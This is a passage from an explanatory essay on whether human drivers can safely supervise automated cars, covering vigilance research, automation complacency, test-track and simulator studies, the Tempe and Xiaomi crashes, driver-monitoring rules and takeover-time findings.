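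People may also become careless because they expect the machine to rescue them. Suppose a backup prevents a fraction c of the crashes that would otherwise happen, and drivers who rely on it get into g times as many dangerous situations. The backup still reduces crashes as long as

g × (1 − c) < 1.

A backup that prevents half of all crashes is worth having unless it makes drivers twice as dangerous. Cicchino's figures for emergency braking come from real drivers who had the system, so they already include the effect of any extra carelessness, and rear-end crashes still fell by half. Nobody has comparable figures for a backup that takes over the steering for long stretches, and drivers have much more reason to rely on that kind of backup.

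Cabrall and colleagues hoped to avoid the problem by hiding the backup, since people can't easily rely on something they don't know about. Hiding it made no measurable difference to distraction, but a drive of under three minutes is too short for anyone to form a habit of relying on the backup. It would also be hard to keep the backup secret from the car's owner, especially once it had intervened a few times.

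## Whether people can keep watching a machine that rarely fails

People usually take much longer than a three-minute drive to come to rely on a machine. Psychologists began to study long watches during the Second World War, when British airmen were searching the Bay of Biscay by radar for German submarines. The airmen missed more submarines as each flight went on, although they were thoroughly trained and had an obvious reason to care. In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why, according to Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*.

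### Mackworth's clock

Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes an experiment in which Mackworth's volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank white dial, one step every second, and had to report when it occasionally skipped a step. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, and people watched for two hours, for one hour, or for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. In the two-hour version, they missed about 16 per cent of the skips in the first half-hour, 26 per cent in the second and 28 per cent in the last.

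Bainbridge took her half-hour limit from experiments of this kind. Shalev calls keeping up performance over long periods "beyond human capacity", but the measured decline in performance is milder than that suggests. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from a US National Research Council study of tank crews and similar teams, puts it at about 10 per cent after the first half-hour, with a slower decline afterwards. After two hours, the volunteers still caught nearly three skips in four, which would be poor for a plant's only safeguard but is much better than not watching at all.

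The half-hour break restored performance completely. A telephone call after an hour, urging people to try harder, also improved it sharply. But telling them that an aircraft had entered a danger zone, and that they should expect more signals, made no difference. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of about 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that feedback on performance helped but urging people to be especially attentive did not. Presumably the telephone call worked because it interrupted the task, not because of what the caller said. These findings suggest that a line in a car's manual telling drivers to pay attention may do little to keep them attentive.

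Psychologists still disagree about why detection falls. The watcher may get worse at telling a signal from everything else, or may see as well as before but become reluctant to report anything, having learned that signals are rare. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by counting false alarms as well as hits. If H is the share of real signals a person reports, and F is the share of non-signals he or she reports by mistake, then

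sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose someone starts with 84 per cent hits and 2 per cent false alarms, which gives a d′ of about 3.05, and the hits later fall to 72 per cent. If the false alarms have also fallen, to 0.7 per cent, d′ is still 3.05 and the person has only become more cautious. If the false alarms have stayed at 2 per cent, d′ has dropped to 2.64 and the person really is worse at spotting the signal.

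The argument has lasted partly because it takes a lot of data to tell 2 per cent from 0.7 per cent. Klein and Feltmate trace it to 1963, when two teams published opposite answers. They also raise a simpler possibility, that people look away, daydream or doze for a while, so hits and false alarms fall together. The remedy depends on the cause, because a daydreamer needs an interruption, whereas someone who has stopped expecting signals may need practice with more of them. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who train with frequent signals later do better even when the signals become rare.

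Supervising a car is much like watching Mackworth's clock. *Human Factors of Monitoring Driving Automation* (Cabrall, 2019), a doctoral thesis by the lead researcher of the Delft experiment, lists the shared features as rare signals, uncertainty about when and where they will come, the need for a quick response, and monotony. But the clock skipped 36 times an hour, while a supervisor of good automation may go for months without a failure, which should make supervising harder. On the other hand, a stationary lorry is much easier to see than a skipping pointer. A control room also differs from the clock because it has many displays. In experiments with 6 to 36 sources of signals, people hardly got worse at detecting signals over several hours, although they missed a fair number throughout.

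### When the machine is already doing the watching

Mackworth's volunteers had no machine to help them and nothing else to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested conditions closer to a supervisor's in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines and dealt with the malfunctions it detected, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the system detected stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

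After about 20 minutes, the people with constant automation caught about 33 per cent of its failures, compared with about 82 per cent for those whose automation varied. When people had only the engines to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently with either version. This suggests that they could see the failures, but that constant automation had led them to spend their attention on steering and fuel. A driver in a self-steering car doesn't have those other tasks, but can easily turn to a phone instead.

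Even at its most reliable, the automation in the experiment missed about two malfunctions every ten minutes. If people grow complacent when failures are that frequent, they seem unlikely to check a machine more carefully when it fails once a year. But the participants had nothing at stake, and a bored volunteer may well neglect a gauge that a pilot would check. The detection rates therefore don't apply to a cockpit, although pilots probably become complacent too.

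A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, even when that evidence is right. It can lead people to follow a wrong instruction or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a 1998 simulator study, the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave airline pilots a false automated alert about an engine. All the pilots who got it shut the engine down, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced it to idle.

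*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices, that simple practice doesn't cure it, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These conclusions weaken the safeguard view, which depends heavily on training. The conclusion about training may be slightly too pessimistic, since training aimed specifically at the bias has led student pilots to miss fewer problems.

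### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

The most troubling evidence about drivers comes from three Volvo test-track experiments with 106 drivers, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018). For *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later reviewed video of the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments.

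Each driver sat in a Volvo XC90 that followed another car round a rural test track near Gothenburg at up to 70 km/h. The car appeared to drive itself, but a safety driver sat in the back seat to run it. Beforehand, 16 of the drivers read instructions and the other 60 had classroom training. The researchers told them all to supervise continuously and to intervene whenever necessary, and gave objects in the lane as an example of something the car could not handle. If drivers looked away for too long or too often, the dashboard showed a message to look at the road, followed by a stronger one if they ignored it. Thirty of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and got a reminder if they took them off for 5 seconds.

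The automation drove the Volvo for 30 minutes without a fault. Then the Volvo came over a crest, and the driver could see something in the lane about 200 metres (11 seconds) ahead, either a rubbish bag or an inflatable car. The car in front soon hid it, then swerved out of the lane and revealed it again with about 3 seconds to go. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. A firm swerve takes about 0.9 seconds, so the driver had about 2 seconds to realise that the Volvo would not avoid the object.

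Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit the object. The reminders did keep people's eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and all but one of the 76 looked at the road continuously for the last two seconds. But of those who crashed, none braked, only about half began to steer, and about a third never touched the wheel.

| Drivers | Crashed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 9 | 30 | 30% |
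| Did not have to | 12 | 46 | 26% |
| Met the inflatable car | 8 | 30 | 27% |
| Met the rubbish bag | 13 | 46 | 28% |
| Reported high trust | 21 | 46 | 46% |
| Reported medium or low trust | 0 | 30 | 0% |

Holding the wheel made no measurable difference, which is a problem for regulators who treat hands on the wheel as a sign of supervision. Pipkorn and colleagues note that it might still help in other emergencies, such as when the car suddenly steers the wrong way.

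High-trust and low-trust drivers both first showed surprise roughly 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, but the typical high-trust driver began to steer only 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the typical low-trust driver. Almost all the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them it wouldn't.

Pipkorn and colleagues explain this with the theory that the brain continually predicts what it will see next and acts when the prediction fails. A driver steering by hand expects to have to act when an object grows larger in the windscreen. A driver who expects the car to brake will let the object grow much larger before anything seems wrong, and by then it may be too late to avoid it. These drivers saw the object but didn't understand that avoiding it was up to them, so they were out of the loop as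 Merat and colleagues define it.

The drivers rated their trust after the event, so whether they had just hit or missed the inflatable car may well have affected their answers. They also knew that they were in an experiment. Nobody in those two experiments drove by hand, so the crash rate has no baseline. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, offers a limited comparison with manual driving. Its drivers started to avoid hazards significantly later when they were supervising than when they were driving, and had less time left before a collision.

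Setting drivers' expectations correctly might in principle solve the problem. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, tested this with 96 drivers in Virginia. They told some drivers that the car's steering was more capable than it was, some that it was less capable, and some the truth. On public roads, drivers with high expectations took their hands off the wheel more, however good the steering was. But when the researchers staged an emergency on a test track, neither what drivers had been told nor the quality of the steering affected how fast they responded.

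The emergency had more effect. Afterwards, drivers in every group kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more, and paid less attention to texting and videos, though their stated trust hardly changed. The session lasted about four hours, so nobody knows whether these changes would have lasted through a month of trouble-free commuting.

Victor and colleagues, a team from a carmaker, conclude that engineers should either stop relying on the driver or make the system so obviously an assistant that the driver keeps driving. The first option is essentially the no-reliance view and the second the active-control view.

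### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 running Uber's software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crossing. The NTSB's 2019 final report combined the software's records with video of the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

| Seconds before impact | The software | The driver |
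|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classed her as a vehicle; the car was doing 44 mph | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changed the class several times, between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised a collision course, then held back from braking for a second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looked up |
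| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switched off as the driver took the wheel; the car was doing 39 mph | Took the wheel |

The software did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second pause because false alarms were making the cars brake hard. During that second, the design relied on the safety driver to deal with any real emergency.

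Vasquez was streaming a television programme on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and called her long distraction a typical effect of complacency. It also blamed Uber for poor oversight of its drivers and for lacking adequate means to counter complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. A camera recorded the driver's face, but managers rarely looked at the footage.

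The Uber driver's failure was simpler than that of the drivers in Gothenburg. She wasn't looking at the road at all, and an automatic check on her gaze could have caught that. The check might not have prevented the crash, because a driver who looks back at the road may still wait for the car to brake. The car's emergency braking system, which Uber had disabled, would probably have helped more. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash for the investigators, that system avoided a collision in 17.

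### How a car checks its driver

The simplest form of driver monitoring measures torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. A hand resting on the rim makes small movements that the steering motor can sense. The check is cheap, but a driver can pass it while reading, or by hanging a weight on the wheel to imitate a hand. Some cars instead have an electrical sensor in the rim that detects skin. This is harder to fool, but it doesn't show where the driver is looking either.

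Cameras can monitor a driver's attention more directly. A small infrared camera near the dashboard tracks the driver's face and estimates which way the head is pointing, even in the dark. Better systems also find the pupils and work out the direction of gaze, so they can detect when a driver is facing forward but glancing down at a phone. The same camera can measure how much of the time the eyelids are nearly shut, a common sign of drowsiness. Sunglasses, hats and glare can make any of these measurements fail.

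A camera can't show whether a driver understands that they need to act, but it may pick up hints. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) examined the half-hour before the obstacle for 54 of the Volvo drivers. Those who went on to crash tended to look at the road less, to keep their gaze unusually fixed on its centre, or to respond slowly to reminders. A rule combining the three signs was very good at identifying the drivers who crashed, but 54 people is a small sample, so the rule needs to be tested on other drivers. The fixed gaze is notable because most monitoring systems would treat it as good behaviour.

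Warnings have a mixed record. Cabrall describes laboratory tests from 1991 in which drowsiness alarms did not reduce the time people spent with their eyes closed. In a large trial, American lorry drivers were less drowsy with a warning system but no less likely to get into dangerous situations. Two programmes did better by sending video of hard braking or swerving to teenage drivers' parents and lorry drivers' managers, who then discussed it with the drivers. Warnings that show a continuous drowsiness score seem to work better than a plain beep.

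False alarms are a large part of the difficulty in monitoring drivers' attention. Suppose a driver is dangerously inattentive 1 per cent of the time, and a monitor that checks regularly detects 90 per cent of those lapses but also gives a false warning in 5 per cent of the other checks. Over 10,000 checks, it gives 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones. Drivers will soon treat the warnings as a nuisance if they find that about five in six are wrong.

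### What the rules require

European rules first required cars to check whether drivers had their hands on the wheel. A 2017 UN rule, cited by Pipkorn and colleagues, requires a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and a sound after 30. A newer UN regulation on driver assistance, in force since September 2024, also requires the car to check whether the driver is looking at the road, and to warn after about five seconds of looking away. Since July 2026, every new car sold in the EU must have a distraction warning, whether or not it can steer itself. Above 50 km/h, the warning must come after about 3.5 seconds of looking down. A car at 50 km/h covers nearly 50 metres in that time, so an accident can happen before even a perfect monitor gives a warning.

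American regulators have relied more on recalls. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all its cars on American roads, after NHTSA investigated Autopilot. The remedy was a software update that made the warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on Autosteer away from a highway, and suspended Autosteer for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. It did not add a camera to cars that lacked one, or confine Autosteer to the roads it was meant for. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, noting that owners had to opt in to part of it and could easily reverse their choice.

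### How drivers adapt

Drivers learn to satisfy an attention monitor without becoming more attentive. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month and received 3,858 attention warnings between them. They usually responded within seconds by nudging the wheel, and fewer warnings escalated as the weeks passed. But as they learned how the warnings worked, they also looked away and did other things more often. A company that counted only escalated warnings would have wrongly concluded that its drivers were becoming more attentive.

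*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports similar findings from interviews. One driver described forgetting to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and locked the driver out of the system. Another found it hard to prove they were holding the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off. Wheel-torque monitoring can therefore cause the kind of confusion that left nobody steering one driver's car in the English study.

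A lockout is at least a penalty the driver notices, provided he can't undo it. McGee could cancel his by shifting the car into Park and back. A week's suspension is much harder to get round, but during it the car is no safer than an ordinary one driven by the same inattentive person, unless the threat of losing the feature changes his habits.

### Asleep at Level 2

By September 2026 NBC News had found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, 17 of them from that year. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that Raja Krishnamoorthi, a congressman from Illinois, cited the videos in a letter to the US transport secretary. He asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards against drivers who cover the cabin camera or use hats and sunglasses to interfere with it. Tesla says Autopilot and its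 more advanced Full Self-Driving both require a fully attentive driver.

The videos are evidence that drivers can sometimes sleep despite the car's monitoring. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many sleepers went unfilmed, and a few of those filmed may have been pretending. Manufacturers are best placed to measure the number of episodes per million miles, since their cars already record warnings and lockouts. There is a similar gap for phone use. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in December 2025 that Full Self-Driving would allow texting depending on the surrounding traffic, although texting while driving is illegal in most American states.

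More capable automation could make the problem worse. A driver whose car makes an error every few thousand miles, rather than every few miles, gets hardly any reminders to watch, yet at Level 2 still has to catch the error. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.9 million cars with Full Self-Driving in October 2025, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. In March 2026 it escalated a separate investigation into whether the system fails to detect problems or warn drivers in poor visibility.

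### What pilots and reactor crews have that drivers lack

Airlines and nuclear plants don't expect one person to watch one display for hours. In a cockpit, the monitoring pilot calls out changes in mode and altitude and the flying pilot confirms them, so each change gives both pilots a reason to look. Warnings sound if the aircraft strays from its assigned altitude or gets too close to the ground. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect signals more reliably and more steadily by ear than by eye, which supports using sound for these warnings. An alarm also changes the task from spotting a faint sign to working out what a loud one means. But an alarm works only if someone foresaw the fault, and none sounded on Korean Air Lines 007.

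Cross-checking helps most when two people are likely to make different mistakes. If each pilot misses 30 per cent of problems, and their misses are unrelated, only 9 per cent of problems will be missed by both. If the same display misleads them both, that share may be close to 30 per cent. In one experiment on automation bias, two-person teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had missed.

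Colleagues can also distract each other. In October 2009 two Northwest Airlines pilots flew about 150 miles past Minneapolis while discussing a new scheduling system over their laptops. They were out of radio contact for more than an hour, until a flight attendant called to ask when they would land.

Mackworth's half-hour is a poor guide to reactor work because operators don't spend the shift watching a single pointer for skips. Crews have several licensed operators, rows of alarms and plenty to do. They test equipment, take readings and, at each change of shift, walk along the panels with the incoming crew to compare the instruments with the written log. These routines break up the watch, and the tests can reveal a fault before the plant needs the equipment. The shifts are long, often 12 hours, and NRC rules generally limit operators to 16 hours of work in any 24 hours and 72 hours in a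 week.

The routines depend on managers who enforce them. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The operators were licensed and had colleagues beside them, some of whom had tolerated the sleeping. The plant had an automatic protection system ready while they slept, which a driver asleep in a Level 2 car doesn't have.

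An employer can assign a second person, schedule a break or read the log. A private driver can supervise a car on a motorway for three hours without any of these safeguards, and a passenger who might notice that the driver is drowsy has no duty to watch.

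## How many seconds drivers need to take back control

A driver who has stopped paying attention can still take back control if the car warns them early enough. Level 3 cars depend on this, and Level 2 cars sometimes give a warning too. In either case, the driver has to switch from a phone, a film or a daydream to controlling a moving car in the time the warning allows.

### From the warning to stable control

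A takeover usually begins with a sound, a dashboard message or a vibration. The driver looks up at the road, puts down whatever they are holding, and moves their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals. The driver then steers or brakes deliberately for the first time and makes corrections until the car is moving steadily under their control. The order can vary, and some drivers grab the wheel before they look up.

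Researchers usually measure only part of the time drivers need to take back control. This part, called "takeover time", runs from the warning, or from the start of the hazard if there is no warning, to the driver's first input. Many studies count an input once the steering wheel has turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved a tenth of its travel. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites findings that drivers get physically ready to drive in about the same time whatever the situation, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. The time to the first deliberate input depends more on understanding the scene.

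Drivers can take much longer to deal with a hazard after their first input than they took to make that input. In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), 38 people took over in a simulator when a pedestrian walked into the road or a crashed car blocked a lane. After their first input, they needed about 15 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds to deal with the crashed car. Azimi and colleagues think the pedestrian was harder because drivers had to keep guessing where he or she would go next. But they counted a hazard as cleared once the car had stopped, changed lanes or passed it. Stopping generally takes longer than changing lanes, so the difference may partly reflect whether drivers chose to stop or change lanes.

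Drivers with little time to take back control can respond quickly but steer or brake poorly because they hurry. In a 2013 experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, drivers with 5 seconds before a hazard responded after 2.1 seconds on average, while those with 7 seconds took 2.9. The faster group had seen less of the road before they acted. Drivers who are short of time tend to overreact, such as by stamping on the brake or swerving without checking the next lane.

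Geometry makes this worse. A car that has to move a distance d sideways in a time t needs a sideways acceleration of roughly

a = 2d/t².

Moving a car 2 metres sideways in 2 seconds takes an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, which passengers would hardly notice. Moving it the same distance in 1 second takes four times the acceleration. A driver who spends the first second reaching for the wheel therefore has to steer much more sharply than one who was already holding it, even if both are equally skilled.

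Pipkorn (2020) argues in *The automation effect* that many experiments have mixed up these two problems. If the warning sounds just as the hazard appears, drivers coming out of automation lose time getting ready, and their rough steering may show only that they started late. On a test track, she warned 17 drivers 5 to 6 seconds before a lead car moved aside and revealed a row of cones. They had been playing a game on a tablet, but all of them took over and got through without touching a cone, driving about as well as they did after manual driving.

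This result is encouraging for Level 3 but limited, because the drivers were Volvo employees who met the same cones three times, and no automated stretch lasted much more than 15 minutes. It still differs sharply from the earlier Volvo experiments, in which the car gave no warning and many drivers watched it hit the obstacle.

### What lengthens a takeover

The largest collection of takeover times is in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These studies gave 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Individual drivers varied more than this, because the standard deviation measures only the spread between averages. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment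 that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and they saw no reason to rush.

That range is too wide for a single figure to represent human takeover time. Drivers with plenty of time check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they take the wheel, so a long takeover may reflect caution rather than an inability to act faster. In urgent situations, such as a collision less than 8 seconds away, drivers took over in 2.25 seconds on average.

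Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies, which gives a better idea of cause and effect:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.3 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and unoccupied | 1.2 seconds longer |
| Other traffic around the car | 0.5 seconds longer |
| Reading or watching something without holding it | 0.3 seconds longer |
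| A sound instead of a visual warning alone | 1.4 seconds shorter |
| Second takeover compared with the first | 1.0 second shorter |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound each rest on five or fewer studies. The phone result is stronger because it appeared in all three of Zhang and colleagues' analyses. A driver holding a phone has to put it down before steering, and moving the arms can take longer than noticing and understanding the warning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that cars should not permit handheld tasks where an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest a mounted screen as safer.

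Traffic adds time because the driver has to find a gap before changing lanes. Few of the studies recorded drowsiness, and closed eyes are only a rough stand-in for it. Age had no consistent effect, although older people generally react more slowly. They may compensate by driving more cautiously or getting less absorbed in other tasks.

### Why the average misleads

Most drivers take back control in about two or three seconds, but a few take much longer. A driver who takes 2.7 seconds is very unlikely to crash if the car gives a ten-second warning. The danger comes from the slowest drivers, and an average gives little information about them.

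Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for reaction times. With an invented median of 2.5 seconds and standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the average is about 2.8 seconds, but about one takeover in 50 lasts more than 7 seconds and about one in 350 lasts more than 10. If a fleet of cars issued a million takeover requests a year, drivers would take more than 10 seconds to respond to nearly 3,000 of them. The curve doesn't include drivers who have fallen asleep.

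The published averages are also too low because the studies leave out drivers who never respond and so have no takeover time. If 19 people respond in 3 seconds and the twentieth hits the obstacle without touching the controls, the average is still 3 seconds. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results how much time is safe.

Liang and colleagues looked at the time budgets that researchers had recommended after testing them, which ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Experiments often use 7 seconds, but some researchers found this too short for distracted drivers to regain a proper understanding of the road. On average, drivers made their first input after 2.65 seconds, which left 6 seconds of the recommended budget. The 6-second average is only a rough guide, because some researchers judged a budget by crashes and others by comfort.

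They propose that giving drivers more time than they need improves results at first, then slowly makes them worse, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may treat a very early request as a false alarm. Nobody has yet measured how results change as the extra time increases. They suggest that a car should estimate each driver's takeover time and add a margin, but a car that underestimated how long a drowsy driver needs would give too little time to someone who needs more than most.

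### Predicting who is ready

To adjust a warning to the driver, the car would need to know how ready the driver is. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) studied 57 drivers in 466 simulated takeovers, with 7 seconds allowed for each. They used questionnaires and eye tracking to estimate drivers' awareness of the situation and their "spare capacity", which is the driver's ability minus the demands of the task. Awareness mainly helped to predict how fast drivers reacted, while spare capacity mattered more for how well they then drove. A camera that checks only whether the driver has seen the road may therefore fail to detect that the driver is still overwhelmed.

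Azimi and colleagues also measured heart activity, sweating and blood flow at the front of the brain. During automated driving, drivers held a conversation, did a memory task or did nothing. Neither task measurably changed how long drivers took to deal with the hazard. The memory task was meant to add to their mental load, but drivers rated it less demanding than doing nothing, and their skin showed fewer signs of arousal. People may have found waiting for a rare failure more stressful than having something to do.

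The body signals changed with the task, but the driving depended mostly on the hazard, which is a problem for anyone hoping to measure readiness with a wristband. Azimi and colleagues take this as a reason to combine several kinds of sensor. On their evidence, identifying the hazard early would probably help at least as much, since a car can warn sooner about a pedestrian than about a parked wreck.

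Other researchers have tried to improve the warning itself. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) added a peppermint scent to a warning sound, hoping to prepare drivers to take back control after 20 dull minutes of automated driving. Eighteen people took part, but equipment faults left only 33 of the 54 planned trials.

| Warning | Average takeover time | Collisions |
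|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 3.78 seconds | 6 of 12 |
| Scent released with the sound | 3.18 seconds | 7 of 13 |
| Scent released 3 seconds before the sound | 2.12 seconds | 3 of 8 |

It is hard to credit the early scent with the best result, because drivers recalled smelling it in only two of those eight trials and each type of warning came with its own version of the scenario. Wang and colleagues make no claim about cause. Drivers thought the scent released with the sound was the most effective, although that group crashed most often. Nearly half of all the trials ended in a collision, even though the drivers had no phone or film to distract them. The researchers had made the hazard severe, so that rate does not show how often drivers would crash on ordinary roads.

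### What a simulator leaves out

Nearly all of these times come from simulators. Only 5 of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' collection used a real car. Nobody gets hurt in a simulator, so some drivers may not hurry. But they also know they are being tested, and many take over repeatedly in one session, so they may be more prepared than drivers on the road. In the experiment with 57 drivers, each person took over nine times, and every request came within a minute of the start, whereas a commuter may go months without a request.

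Researchers also exclude some takeovers from their data. Liang, Kästle and colleagues left out 16 in which people either acted before the request or forgot to press the button that switched the car to manual. That is reasonable in a study of how well people drive after taking over, but drivers who forget the button are among the cases that matter most to a carmaker.

Times from real cars can be very different. The review by Liang, Calvert and van Lint includes 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which took an average of 1.14 seconds. The drivers were largely trained testers whose job was to watch the road, so their times don't show how quickly a customer watching a film would take over. Simulators, as Pipkorn also points out, are more reliable for comparisons, such as whether holding a phone slows people down, than for the exact number of seconds. That is a good reason not to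 write 2.72 seconds into a safety case.

### Two cases at 30 metres per second

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car covers 300 metres during a ten-second warning. An average driver makes a first input after about 82 metres, more than 7 seconds before the car would reach an obstacle at the end of those 300 metres. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 64 metres to stop, so a driver who does nothing for 7.8 seconds can still stop in time.

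If an obstacle appears 100 metres ahead and the car gives no warning, the driver has 3.3 seconds before impact. To stop in time, the driver must be braking fully within 1.2 seconds.

| Full braking begins after | Distance left | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 70 metres | The car stops in time |
| 1.5 seconds | 55 metres | 41 km/h |
| 2.25 seconds, the average in urgent situations | 32 metres | 76 km/h |
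| 2.72 seconds, the overall average | 18 metres | 91 km/h |

A driver who responds after 2.25 seconds could still barely manage to swerve, if the next lane is empty and the first attempt at steering is right. Faster reactions would help a little in the second case, but seeing further ahead would help far more. Zhang and colleagues agree and recommend sensors that detect hazards further away, or cars that warn each other by radio.

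### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

The main international rule for Level 3 cars is UN Regulation 157, which countries began to apply in 2021. If the driver does not respond to the warning, known as a "transition demand", the car must carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally means slowing to a stop with the hazard lights on. Pipkorn notes that the 2020 draft allowed the car to begin this no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand. The final regulation kept that limit, except for severe faults, and requires the warning to become more insistent within 4 seconds. The car must also brake or steer by itself if a collision is imminent, even during those 10 seconds.

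This design largely avoids relying on the driver, although the car must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and showing signs of being awake.

The price is the distance the car needs. For an event it knows about in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the car has to issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching it even if nobody responds. The regulation limits ordinary braking in this manoeuvre to 4 metres per second squared. At a speed v, in metres per second, a car that waits the full 10 seconds therefore needs

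10v + v²/8 metres.

A ten-second warning followed by a gentle stop takes about 200 metres at 60 km/h, 410 metres at 108 km/h and 520 metres at 130 km/h. The car can allow for the end of a motorway because it is on the map, but roadworks that began that morning may not be. If the car detects them 250 metres ahead, it has room for the full warning and a gentle stop at 60 km/h, but at 108 km/h it has to start slowing earlier or brake harder.

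The first version of the regulation limited automated driving to 60 km/h. An amendment that took effect in 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h, but no carmaker has sold a car whose automation works up to that speed.

| Level 3 car | First offered | Top speed in Level 3 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Legend | Japan, 2021 | 50 km/h | Honda leased 100 cars and then ended the model |
| Mercedes S-Class and EQS | Germany, 2022 | 60 km/h, later 95 | Mercedes left the system out of the updated S-Class in January 2026 |
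| BMW 7 Series | Germany, 2024 | 60 km/h | BMW reportedly dropped it from the 2026 update |

These systems worked only on mapped motorways in good conditions, and at first only in slow traffic. Mercedes gave weak demand and high costs as its reasons, and said it planned to return with a later version. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Jeep, had developed a Level 3 system but reportedly shelved it in 2025, also because of cost and doubts about demand.

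Carmakers have mostly withdrawn from Level 3 systems, apparently because buyers did not want to pay thousands of euros to look away from the road in traffic jams. Failed takeovers were not the reason, though there were too few of these cars, moving too slowly, for their record to show much about how reliably drivers take over. Mercedes has instead put its effort into more capable Level 2 systems, which work in far more places. Google had moved in the opposite direction years earlier, when it stopped relying on drivers to take over at all. The shift to Level 2 is worrying for driver response because a Level 2 car doesn't have to give its driver ten seconds' warning, or any warning at all.

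### The Xiaomi crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province, China, with its Level 2 system on. Roadworks had closed the carriageway ahead, and barriers diverted traffic to the other side. The car hit a concrete barrier and caught fire, and the three university students inside died.

Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's records a few days later. About eight minutes before the crash, the car had warned the driver to hold the wheel. At 22:44:24 it warned of an obstacle and began to slow. One second later the driver had taken over, turned the wheel about 22 degrees to the left and pressed the brake pedal about a third of the way. A second after that, the wheel was almost straight again and the pedal was only slightly further down. The car crashed between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28, at roughly 97 km/h.

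The driver first responded about a second after the warning, well under half the average in Zhang and colleagues' collection, so by the usual measure this was an excellent takeover. It did not prevent the crash because the driver had only two to four seconds in all, during which the car covered 60 to 120 metres. Stopping from 116 km/h takes about 74 metres of full braking, on top of the roughly 32 metres the car travelled before the driver acted. Full braking might just have stopped the car if the warning came four seconds before impact, but not if it came two or three seconds before. The partial braking looks like what Liang and colleagues describe, a fast response from somebody who had not yet understood how bad the situation was, though the records cannot confirm this.

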